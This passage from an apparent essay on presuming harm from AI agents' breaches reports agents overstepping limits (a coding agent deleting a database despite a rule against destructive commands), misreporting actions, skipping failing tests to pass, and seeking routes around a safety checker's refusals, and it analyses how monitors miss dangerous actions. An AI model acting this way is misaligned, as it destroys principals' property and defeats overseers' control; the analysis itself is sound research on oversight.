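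Greabe would abandon the two classes of error. An appeals court would set aside a conviction after any error, constitutional or not, unless it was highly probable that the error had not affected the judgment. The court could also correct errors that undermine fundamental constitutional values, even if they had not affected the judgment. His examples include biased judges, the denial of a lawyer, racial discrimination and deliberate misconduct by officials. Several of these are already structural errors, so his proposal keeps a list of errors that need no proof of harm and gives judges more freedom to add to it.

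## Whether a presumption of harm suits AI agents

Suppose a law treated harm as established whenever an AI agent did something its principal had forbidden. A firm whose agent deleted records during a freeze would have to prove the deletion but not any loss. Much of the rule's appeal is that nobody would have to argue about severity case by case. But the rule makes sense only if courts' reasons for presuming harm also apply to software.

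Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research that borrows from law in this way, including work that uses legal concepts as a blueprint for reliable AI systems. They warn that some concepts built around people, such as intent, may not suit AI. That matters less here, because a presumption of harm can depend on what an agent did, regardless of why. A bigger difficulty is that courts presume harm for several reasons, and agents' failures fit some of them much better than others. The Supreme Court gave three in *Weaver v. Massachusetts*: the right protects something other than the outcome, the error's effect is too hard to measure, or the error always makes the trial unfair.

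### Decisions that belong to the principal

Defendants may represent themselves even when a lawyer would do better. A principal might claim a similar interest in controlling its own affairs.

Property law sometimes protects such an interest without proof of loss. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company delivering a mobile home in Wisconsin asked a couple if it could cross their field. They refused, but the company ploughed a path through the snow and crossed anyway, without damaging the land. A jury awarded the couple $1 in compensation and $100,000 to punish the company. A lower court struck out the $100,000, but the state's supreme court reinstated it.

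Computers get less protection. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee emailed thousands of Intel's staff to criticise the company, and continued after Intel told him to stop. California's supreme court rejected Intel's trespass claim because the emails had not damaged or impaired its computers. An agent that opens a forbidden folder and changes nothing behaves much like the delivery crew, but a California court would probably reject a trespass claim over it for the same reason.

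The difference makes some sense, because control matters in itself for some decisions and only as a means for others. If a woman forbids her agent to tell her family about a diagnosis and it tells them, it has wronged her even if they take the news well. A freeze on database changes, like the PocketOS rule against destructive commands, has little value apart from the data it protects. If the agent ignores the freeze and the data is found intact, the firm may still want to know why the agent ignored it, but there is no obvious injury to presume.

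So the argument from control supports presuming harm for a fairly short list of personal decisions. It doesn't support large compensation even for those, since the Wisconsin couple received a dollar for the trespass itself.

### Effects that nobody can measure

Kentel Weaver's jury selection was closed to the public, and nobody can rerun it with the doors open to see whether the verdict changes. Appeals judges can only speculate about whether an error changed a verdict, and Winkelman, Yokum and colleagues argue that the judges' answers are probably biased. One reason is that a judge who has read inadmissible evidence can't easily forget it. The researchers piloted an alternative that uses randomised experiments with simulated jurors to estimate an error's effect.

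Wetmore (2026), in *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity*, traces how judges conducting harmless-error review moved from assessing an error's effect on the verdict towards relying on their own view of the defendant's guilt. A firm reviewing its agent could make the same mistake by asking whether the final result was acceptable rather than whether the breach made it worse.

Engineers can often test whether an error caused harm much better than a court can. Suppose an agent misreads a delivery date at step 12 of a purchasing task and overpays a supplier. If the operator saved the state of the system at step 12, an engineer can restore it, correct the date and run the remaining steps 200 times, then run them another 200 times with the misread date. If the agent overpays in 150 runs with the wrong date and 10 with the right one, the misreading raised the chance of overpayment from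 5% to 75%. It would then be hard to argue that the error was harmless or that its effect could not be measured.

Rerunning the agent requires the saved state and the same version of the model, which its developer may have withdrawn. Websites and people also have to respond as they did the first time. Even a perfect rerun shows what the agent would have done, not what anyone lost. For example, Crane could have repeated the PocketOS deletion 200 times without learning whether Railway kept off-site copies.

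A rerun also requires someone to know which error to remove. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns AI tools for lawyers, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. A reader can check an invented citation against a legal database. If the tool missed a binding precedent, nothing in the draft shows the gap, and the reader can find it only by redoing the research. Justice Marshall raised the same problem with his example of a witness who was never interviewed.

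Agents can act on errors before anyone checks. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a small test of decisions such as whether to uphold an earlier ruling or send it back. Two ordinary agent designs made five and six wrong decisions, and all of these errors took effect without a warning. The paper's own design made two wrong decisions and sent both to a human reviewer. A system could also get all its errors reviewed by sending every decision to a person, so the design's value also depends on how many correct decisions it delays.

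Leaked secrets are also hard to trace. If an agent sends a firm's price list to a stranger, a log may record the message but not whether the stranger passed the list to a competitor. Difficulty of measurement therefore supports presuming harm from some omissions and leaks, and in cases where an operator failed to keep records that would have shown whether harm occurred. It is a poor reason to presume harm from a visible deletion.

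### Breaches that nearly always do harm

Courts presume that a trial without a lawyer was unfair because they already know that such trials are unfair. For AI agents, someone would still have to collect evidence that a given type of failure causes harm. Operator's unauthorised egg purchase counts against presuming harm from unauthorised purchases in general, since the harm was at most $31.

Wang and colleagues' corpus can't supply the missing rate, because it leaves out breaches that did no harm. A developer would need logs of all breaches of a given type, including those that nobody complained about.

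The sample can be fairly small if nearly every breach does harm. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of some type of breach does harm, a developer would need 59 randomly chosen examples, all harmful. If one were harmless, it would need 93 in total. But the result might depend more on the customers than on the agent, because the same deletions might pass the test at firms without backups but would fail it at firms with good ones.

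Defining a type of failure more narrowly makes the cases within it more uniform. "Unauthorised deletion" covers the loss of anything from a temporary file to a hospital's records, while "deletion of the only copy of data the principal still needs" covers only serious losses. But the narrower definition already includes the harm, and anyone relying on the presumption must first prove that there was no other copy.

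A breach can also be harmless because the agent had good grounds to act and only skipped a required step. In *Weaver*, the Supreme Court observed that judges may sometimes close a courtroom if they first make the proper findings. A judge who had good grounds but forgot to state them would violate the right to a public trial, but the Court was not persuaded that such a trial would be fundamentally unfair. Similarly, an agent that must ask before deleting anything does no damage if it deletes a duplicate file without asking and its principal would gladly have approved the deletion.

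### Aidid's threshold for AI errors

The closest proposal to a presumption of harm for AI concerns a different setting, criminal appeals. In *Harmless AI Error*, Aidid (2026) considers what appeals courts should do when AI used in a criminal proceeding makes an error. He argues that AI makes different kinds of errors from people, partly because its methods are so unlike human reasoning. A language model, for instance, turns words into numbers and back. These errors can be hard to anticipate or even detect, and their technical nature may hide a violation of the defendant's constitutional rights.

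Aidid thinks courts will struggle to apply the usual harmless-error rule to AI. He proposes an "AI error threshold" to separate errors that courts can handle in the ordinary way from those that need stricter scrutiny, similar to that given to structural errors. He uses arbitrariness as the dividing line.

Suppose prosecutors use an AI tool to summarise 300 hours of jail phone calls. If the tool gets a street name wrong, a court can listen to the recording and weigh the mistake against the other evidence. But if the tool attributes threats to the defendant whenever a television is on in the background, which has nothing to do with who was speaking, a court might reasonably refuse to guess how far the error influenced the case. People object to arbitrary treatment by the state even when a fair process would have led to the same result.

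In Aidid's setting, however, the AI is not the defendant's agent, and the defendant usually has no say in which tools the police, prosecutors or judge use. Crane chose his coding agent, gave it work and could have stopped using it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) draws a similar contrast between a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle and a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI on them. Aidid's defendant and the renters who arrived to find no record of their bookings are more like the patient. Aidid's reasoning therefore gives more support to outsiders affected by an agent than to the principal who deployed it.

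Arbitrariness would also be a poor guide to severity. The PocketOS agent was apparently trying to fix a credential mismatch, so the deletion was reckless but not arbitrary. If an agent put every ninth heading in capitals for no reason, an editor could fix the capitals in a minute. Developers might still want to investigate arbitrary errors first, because errors they can't explain are harder to predict.

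Herbosch would resist a special category for AI. He argues that agents mostly fit existing law on civil wrongs, which needs adjusting rather than replacing. He says causation problems in AI cases closely resemble those in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Some US courts deal with this by compensating for the lost chance. If a doctor's mistake cut a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 10%, these courts award roughly 30% of the full damages. The reruns in the purchasing example could supply the percentages for a similar award. A criminal court can't scale a conviction to a probability in this way, which is perhaps why Aidid needs a threshold and Herbosch doesn't.

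### What European law presumes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its revised law on defective products, presumes almost everything except harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The new rules were originally set to start after 9 December, which left products released on the 9th covered by neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

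Recitals in the agreed September 2024 text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) confirm that software, including an AI system used over the internet, is a product and that an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer can be liable even if it took every reasonable care.

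Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts presume the defect or the link under certain conditions.

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
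| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut every one of these presumptions. There is no row for damage, because the directive never presumes it.

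Suppose a man asks an agent on his home computer to clear a temporary folder, and it wipes the whole drive, including ten years of family photographs. He could argue that this was an obvious malfunction. If the court agreed, it would presume a defect. It would also presume that the defect caused the loss, because lost files are typical of a defect that makes an agent delete too much. The maker could try to rebut both presumptions. The man would still have to prove that the photographs existed and what their loss cost him. If a recovery firm charged €900 to restore them, he could claim the €900. If he downloaded them again for free, he would not automatically have suffered a financial loss. Compensation for distress would depend on national law.

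The recitals deal with several difficulties peculiar to AI. A claimant who says that proof is too difficult doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes causation hard to establish. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If the law requires a product to keep logs and it can't, the court presumes a defect, so the company that should have created the record bears the consequences of its absence instead of the claimant.

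The maker can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to the injured person. But a court may reduce the award if that person was also at fault, for instance by switching off a confirmation step after several warnings.

Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose a similar presumption for a different kind of injury. When an advanced and opaque AI system makes consequential decisions about individuals, courts would presume that it malfunctioned, and the defendant could rebut this. In discrimination cases, they derive from this a second rebuttable presumption, that the system has a "disparate impact", meaning that it disadvantages a protected group. This second presumption goes further than Article 10, because the unequal effect is itself part of the claimant's complaint.

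### The three deletions under the directive

None of the 2026 deletions would have led to compensation under the directive, even if all the victims had been in Europe and the products new enough to qualify. The directive protects people, not companies, which excludes PocketOS and Mastiff. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, and a season of television, a customer database and William Baude's lecture notes are all plainly professional. Baude also restored his files from Dropbox, which would be a second obstacle to compensation.

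The renters are individuals, but a missed booking, like an unwanted purchase of eggs, is a purely economic loss, and such losses do not by themselves create liability under the directive. Everyone affected may still have claims under contract law or other national rules, which the directive does not affect.

The exclusion for data is stricter than the one for other property. If an agent ruins a photographer's laptop by making it overheat, she can claim for the laptop even if she uses it partly for work, but she can't claim for any photographs the agent deletes if she also uses them professionally. The European Union's stated reason is to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. In effect, lawmakers decided that many real losses weren't worth litigating in this kind of case.

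They ease proof of defect and causation because manufacturers know much more than injured people about how a product works. That reason doesn't apply to damage. Crane couldn't examine how Claude worked, but he knew which bookings were missing and how he had spent his Saturday. If he had sued Cursor's maker, a presumption of harm would have relieved him of proving damage, which was the part of the case he knew most about.

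This also distinguishes most agents' principals from a trust's beneficiary, who may be unable to find out whether the trustee paid a fair price. A principal's position becomes similar when the agent conceals a mistake or leaks information, or when its vendor holds the only useful logs, because the principal may then not know that there is a loss to prove.

### What a new trial does that damages can't

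A criminal court can presume harm without measuring it. It sets aside the conviction, and the state may try the defendant again. If the error made no difference, the second jury will probably convict too, and the presumption will have led to an unnecessary trial. A court that orders damages has to choose a sum, and it can't determine from the existence of harm alone whether to award $50 or $5 million, and if there was no harm, the claimant still keeps the money.

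Fixed sums are one way round this. US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, usually without proof of actual loss. Legislators could set a similar tariff for unauthorised purchases by agents. A tariff would be less useful for deletions, because a sum that made sense for a lost folder of receipts would be trivial to a firm that had lost its accounts.

Redesigning an agent is more like ordering a new trial than awarding damages. A developer that changes a model or adds a confirmation step needs to know whether the breach was serious enough to justify the work, not exactly what each customer lost. Buhl and colleagues' safety case assumes that every error is as bad as it could be. This makes the developer more cautious but doesn't require anyone to pay, unlike a presumption of harm in court.

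Agents also differ from lawyers in that a fault in one copy of a model is likely to be in the others, while one lawyer's lapse is weak evidence about other lawyers. European product law already has a way to handle shared faults. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on Boston Scientific pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a group with a significantly higher failure rate than normal. The court held that a device from such a group could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. The new directive's recitals likewise allow a court to find a product defective because another product from the same production series was defective.

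All copies of one version of a model resemble products from a single production series. But whether an agent does damage also depends on its instructions, tools and permissions, which differ between customers.

A defect can affect every firm that uses a model without harming all of them. Suppose a fault leads a model to make an unauthorised deletion at 1,000 firms, but only 300 of them lose money, $1,000 each. If a court conclusively presumed a $1,000 loss at every firm, the developer would pay $1 million for $300,000 of damage. A fairer rule would presume the defect for all 1,000 firms and require each to prove its loss.

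A presumption of harm also has to apply against someone. In a criminal appeal, that is the state, which ran the trial. The PocketOS deletion involved a model developer, the maker of the coding tool, a hosting company and a founder who had created a token with too much access. The directive would let an injured private user claim against the maker of a defective product and, in many cases, the maker of the defective component that caused the problem. Those companies could then dispute their shares of the liability without making the user wait.

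In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) offers a test for the related question of when a business should pay for harm its AI causes, regardless of fault. He asks what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He rejects such liability for AI financial advisers because the remaining risk is that markets fall. A fall would hit all the advisers' clients at once, and the advisers can neither control it nor insure against it.

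For PocketOS, the answers to Logue's questions are mixed. Railway could reduce the risk by delaying deletions, as it later did. Crane could have used a narrower token or kept separate backups. The model developer could train against destructive commands, but a small fault in a widely used model might cause thousands of losses on one day, and that risk is hard to insure. A rule that presumed harm against the developer alone would give Railway and Crane less reason to take their own, probably cheaper, precautions.

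### Four rules and what they might cost

In *Weaver*, the Supreme Court said that the term "structural error" has no "talismanic significance" beyond its legal effect. A label such as "catastrophic breach" would likewise be useful only if people knew its consequences, and at least four are possible.

A law could require the claimant to prove harm, presume harm unless the defendant disproves it, or presume harm conclusively. It could also require someone to investigate whether a breach caused harm, without presuming that it did.

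Hasday (2025) quotes the judge and economist Richard Posner's view that legal procedure should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the procedure. A court can decide wrongly by overlooking a real harm or by finding one that didn't happen. *Analyzing the Harmfulness of Trial Errors* argues similarly that, in criminal appeals, the public loses confidence when courts miss errors that convicted innocent people, and also when they allow guilty people endless appeals.

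Suppose a breach has a 30% chance of having done harm, and assign a loss of 10 to missing a real harm and a loss of 2 to finding harm where there was none. If a court never finds harm, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If it always presumes harm, the expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is lower even though the presumption is wrong 70% of the time. With these losses, always presuming harm is the better of the two policies whenever the chance of harm is above 2/(10 + 2), or about 17%.

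The figure of 3 for having no presumption holds only if claimants can never prove a real harm. If they can prove two thirds of real harms, it falls to 1, which is less than the 1.4 for a presumption. The two figures are equal when claimants can prove about 53% of real harms. Principals can probably prove a larger share than that for visible deletions and a much smaller share for leaks. For example, if a firm can prove only one in ten of the harms that follow from leaked price lists, the figure for having no presumption is 2.7.

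The comparison also needs assumptions about the other two rules. Under a rebuttable presumption, a hearing costs 0.2, and defendants overturn 60% of the false findings and 5% of the true ones. An investigation costs 0.3 and reaches the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not there was harm. The first row of the table again assumes that claimants can prove nothing. All of these figures are invented.

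| Rule | Cost if 1% of breaches do harm | Cost if 30% do | Cost if 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption, and no harm ever proved | 0.10 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Conclusive presumption | 1.98 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| Investigation only | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.22 |

No rule costs least at every rate of harm. If almost no breaches of some type do harm, as may be true of small purchases, even an investigation costs more than it saves. If 30% do harm, an investigation costs least. If nearly all do, a conclusive presumption costs least, which matches the courts' practice when a defendant has no lawyer. A rebuttable presumption never costs least, but it never costs more than 1, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who had no idea what share of breaches did harm.

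An investigation is especially worthwhile when one simple fact largely determines whether harm occurs. For example, harm might follow 30% of deletions because 30% of firms have no working backup. Checking whether a particular firm has one might take an hour, and the result would put the chance of harm close to either zero or one. A trial court has no equivalent fact to look up. Investigating leaks and omissions would take more work and produce more errors, which restores the case for a rebuttable presumption, especially if the vendor has the logs.

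The calculation leaves out how people would respond. If a logged breach automatically meant paying damages, companies would have a reason to log less. The EU's presumption against products that lack required logs gives companies a reason to keep them, but only where the law requires logging. Developers might also make agents ask permission so often that the checks burden customers more than the breaches did.

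Delay also makes an error harder to remedy, which is partly why Weaver, who complained five years late, had to prove harm. An operator that hears of a breach the next day can save its logs, restore files and perhaps rerun the task. A year later, it may have deleted the logs, and the developer may have retired the model. A law could presume harm for breaches that a principal reports within 30 days and require proof after that. For a hidden error, the 30 days would have to start when the principal could reasonably have discovered it. The European Union's three-year limit on product claims similarly runs from the day the injured person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

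## Whether severity can be judged before the agent acts

Courts and product-liability rules deal with harm that has already happened. Preventing a grave failure is harder because somebody has to recognise it before the agent carries out the action it proposes. This is true whether "grave" means large, irreparable, harmful on average or forbidden.

Researchers usually study failures by reading a finished trace, the record of an agent's messages, commands and results. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the "critical failure" in each of 170 failed runs, meaning the first mistake from which the agent never recovered. The annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on a typical trace and mostly agreed with one another, but they knew how each run had ended. In one run, the agent recovered from an early web browsing problem by switching to a file tool, but later failed for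 good when it made up a file path. In 44 runs of the Magentic-One system, the annotators marked 295 failures, of which only one per run was critical, and a person watching live would have had to guess which one.

"Unrecoverable" in that study means that the agent couldn't finish its task, but the same difficulty applies to damage. Someone checking the PocketOS agent's command before it ran could have seen that it would delete a storage volume, but probably not whether a copy of the data would survive. An advance judgement therefore has to cover the range of effects an action might have, which is harder than scoring completed transcripts, as Princeton's severity judge did.

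### Failures that people expect to miss

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) reports that experienced users think the most serious failures are also the hardest to notice. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about agents and coding tools. One researcher read posts from each community until she had found 15 in which an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. The team used these 120 posts to build an initial list of failure categories. They then had a language model search samples of up to 10% of all the posts for failures that fitted no category, checked its suggestions by hand, and stopped when a round produced nothing new. This added six categories, for a total of 23.

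In its second use, as a classifier, the model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, about 95% of the categories it assigned were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures.

| Group | Categories | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 3 | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence | 4 | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction |
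| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | Reports actions it never took |
| Autonomy boundaries | 6 | 15.7% | Takes a consequential action without asking |
| Social norms | 4 | 6.8% | Agrees with the user against the evidence |
| Exposure of information | 1 | 2.5% | Shows one customer's data to another |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1 | 1.9% | Skips a failing test so that the tests pass |

Unlike the corpus of 695 incidents, this one includes failures that did no damage.

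In July and August 2026, 73 people who often delegate work to agents rated 23 categories of agent failure. Each person rated five categories, each with a short scenario based on real posts, and every category had between 14 and 17 raters. They scored how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice, both from 1 to 5. Bypassing security controls scored highest for seriousness, at 4.24, followed by exposing information, at 4.14. Misdescribing the agent's own tools scored 1.83, and asking permission unnecessarily scored 1.93. People tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly opposite.

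This finding is about what participants expected, since nobody tested whether they would have caught the failures. Many were rating failures they had only imagined. Only one of the 14 people who rated exposure of information had experienced it, and only five of the 17 who rated bypassing security had seen an agent do it. People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious and about 0.5 points easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. The correlation may therefore come partly from asking people about unfamiliar dangers. It's also possible that some participants had suffered a leak without finding out, which would produce the same answers but be much more worrying.

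Users' memories are a poor basis for listing dangerous actions. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any scenarios, only about half described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A firm that asked its staff which actions needed approval would probably get an incomplete list.

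The participants' most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions (36% of their suggestions). This helps if the agent misunderstood what they wanted, but the PocketOS agent already had a rule against destructive commands. Research may not help much yet either. The team found 214 surveys, benchmarks, workshops and other signs of organised research on these failures, but only 20 concerned agents acting for a user.

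### Judging the kind of action

If nobody can predict the outcome of a particular action, a firm can still judge in advance what kind of action it is. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends choosing how closely to monitor an agent by three factors:

- **Stakes**, or how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high if the agent can reach sensitive financial data, affect someone's health or alter critical code, and low if it writes web pages, schedules meetings or summarises documents.
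- **Reversibility**, or how easily somebody can correct a failure. The examples of irreversible actions are payments, deletions and sent messages. Work in a test environment is reversible.
- **Affordances**, or what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that picks its own tools and remembers earlier sessions has more of them than one that follows a fixed workflow.

The first two factors resemble two of the rival views about what makes a failure catastrophic. The third concerns how failures arise, because an agent with more freedom can go wrong in subtler ways and carry a mistake through more steps. A firm can assess all three before the agent starts work, but Partnership on AI doesn't provide a formula for combining them, and an ordinary kind of task can lead to a serious mistake.

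OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of Operator, the company's web-browsing agent, before it added safeguards. OpenAI ran the agent on 100 prompts like those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. Operator made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI called the other five irreversible to some degree or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a food order with the wrong item, and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

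Setting a medication reminder is a scheduling task, which Partnership on AI treats as low-stakes. The user could correct a wrong reminder in seconds, if they noticed before missing a dose. The wrong dinner order was much harder to reverse but mattered less. OpenAI put both errors in one group, which shows why "irreversible" and "severe" need separate labels. The sample was also small, and five cases in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

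Even reversibility is hard to classify. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, which includes anything that sends content to outsiders. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original class, and 67 were higher. Some differences depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change, or whether the user could restore the old state without help. The review shows how much the ratings depend on such assumptions, although a co-author's review can't establish which rating was right.

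In another proposal, *Revisable by Design* (2026), the tools determine what share of a task's actions can be reversed, and that share is known before work begins. That holds only if someone has described the tools correctly. Railway had two ways to delete a volume, and only one left time to reverse the deletion, so a label that covered both as "delete volume" would have been wrong for one of them.

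*POLAR* (2026) scores each proposed call instead. A call gets a high score if another call can exactly reverse it, a lower one if its effects can only be compensated for, and zero if it uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system. Robots have to judge reversibility by sight, with mixed results. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), general-purpose models that could interpret images were almost useless at recognising irreversible situations when simply asked. A small classifier trained on the models' internal data did well, but not on kinds of task that differed from those it was trained on.

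### How well a predictor works

Anthropic has put a predictor into everyday use in its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask the user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which another model checks risky commands before they run. A fast filter flags doubtful commands, and the checker then reasons about those more carefully. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision.

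The full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. The checker was therefore better at detecting destructive actions than at judging whether the user had authorised them. This is a difficulty for the breach view, which depends on judging authorisation.

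BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of an independent stress test with much worse results. In that test, 81% of dangerous actions got through, and the system blocked 19.8% of safe ones. If those rates are right, it blocked safe actions slightly more often than dangerous ones. Some dangerous actions got through because they never reached the checker, since Claude Code lets an agent edit files within its project without a check. But the checker still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. The test used deliberately varied instructions for jobs such as deleting old branches of code, so its rates may not apply to ordinary work. However, Anthropic's 52 cases are a small sample to weigh against it.

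Developers also measure how often a model tries something destructive. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has a section on avoiding accidental data destruction. According to a summary on the website Tabbit, two versions, Sol and Terra, scored 0.44 and 0.37 on a measure that combines avoiding destruction with doing the task correctly. A buyer can't work out from this combined score how often either model would delete the wrong data. OpenAI says that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions. A lower rate is welcome, but the remaining cases are harder to pick out because they are rarer.

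### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, and a detector catches 99% of catastrophic actions but raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it catches 99 of the 100 catastrophic ones and raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 102 is real.

In general, if a fraction b of actions are catastrophic, and the detector catches a fraction s of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then the fraction of its alarms that are real is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). The table applies the same assumed rate of catastrophe to Anthropic's published figures.

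| Detector | Catches | False-alarm rate | Alarms per million actions | Catastrophes missed | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 99% | 1% | 10,098 | 1 | 1 in 102 |
| Anthropic's first filter alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | About 85,000 | 7 | 1 in 911 |
| Anthropic's full system | 83% | 0.4% | About 4,100 | 17 | 1 in 49 |

The hypothetical detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000 for half of its alarms to be real.

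The detector can still be worth using. If each check costs $2, reviewing the 10,098 alarms costs about $20,000, or roughly $200 for each catastrophe caught. That is far less than the loss if a catastrophe costs $5 million. The calculation assumes that reviewers remain attentive after a hundred false alarms.

A firm can also make each alarm more likely to be real by checking only the types of action where catastrophes are likely. If all catastrophes occur among deletions, payments and outgoing messages, and these make up 1% of actions, then one action in 100 within that class is catastrophic. The same detector would raise 198 alarms per million actions overall, and half would be real. It might be less accurate within the class, though, because a harmless deletion looks more like a catastrophic one than a harmless search does.

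### How people read approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove users are careless, because if only one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly everything.

The company's experiment is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught six of the 116 it allowed, so adding human review after the checker would have stopped very few more.

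Anthropic sells the product and published the results to justify making the checker the default. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where a deleted database would have done them no harm, and developers might be more careful with their own. But when Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much people used agents.

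Fatigue is one possible reason people approve an agent's actions without reading the prompts carefully. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may instead reflect tiredness or a deadline.

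Permission prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, doesn't show what the script will delete. People object more often when they have something they can judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected line-by-line changes to code were also less likely to approve destructive commands.

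### Asking, predicting and undoing

The simplest approach is to have the agent ask a person before every action in a risky class, such as all deletions. Nobody has to predict severity, and a firm can write the rule in a sentence. But answering the requests takes people's time, and the rule misses anything outside the class. It also depends on the agent following it. In OpenAI's tests, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI reports that a later version did so in 94%, and before every financial transaction in the test set. A more refined classification may not save much effort. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have asked 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 under a simple rule of asking before any action that writes data.

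An agent interrupts people less if it asks them only when a predictor raises an alarm. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Auto mode mostly does without a human reviewer, because the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer route. A false alarm therefore often leads to one retry rather than an interruption. Sometimes the agent asks the user directly, and after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. But looking for another way round a refusal can itself be a problem if the user objected to the whole idea. The predictor also misses cases it wasn't built to recognise, a weakness it shares with agents that ask a mentor for help only in unfamiliar situations.

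The third response is to make actions reversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of whatever an agent is about to overwrite or delete. Another option is a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can do little harm. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. These methods require storage and setup time, and they can't take back a sent email or a leaked price list.

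Undoing an agent's action can cause further damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone else edits a file after the agent does. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when the edits overlapped, a person had to decide how to combine them.

The next table compares the responses over a million actions, 100 of them catastrophic. The figures are invented, except for the 13.6% catch rate, which comes from Anthropic's experiment. The risky class contains 10,000 actions, including 95 of the catastrophic ones. The predictor is the hypothetical one above, and a saved copy could reverse 80 of the 100 catastrophes. In the last column, reviewers catch only 13.6% of what they are shown, and people notice half of the reversible losses too late.

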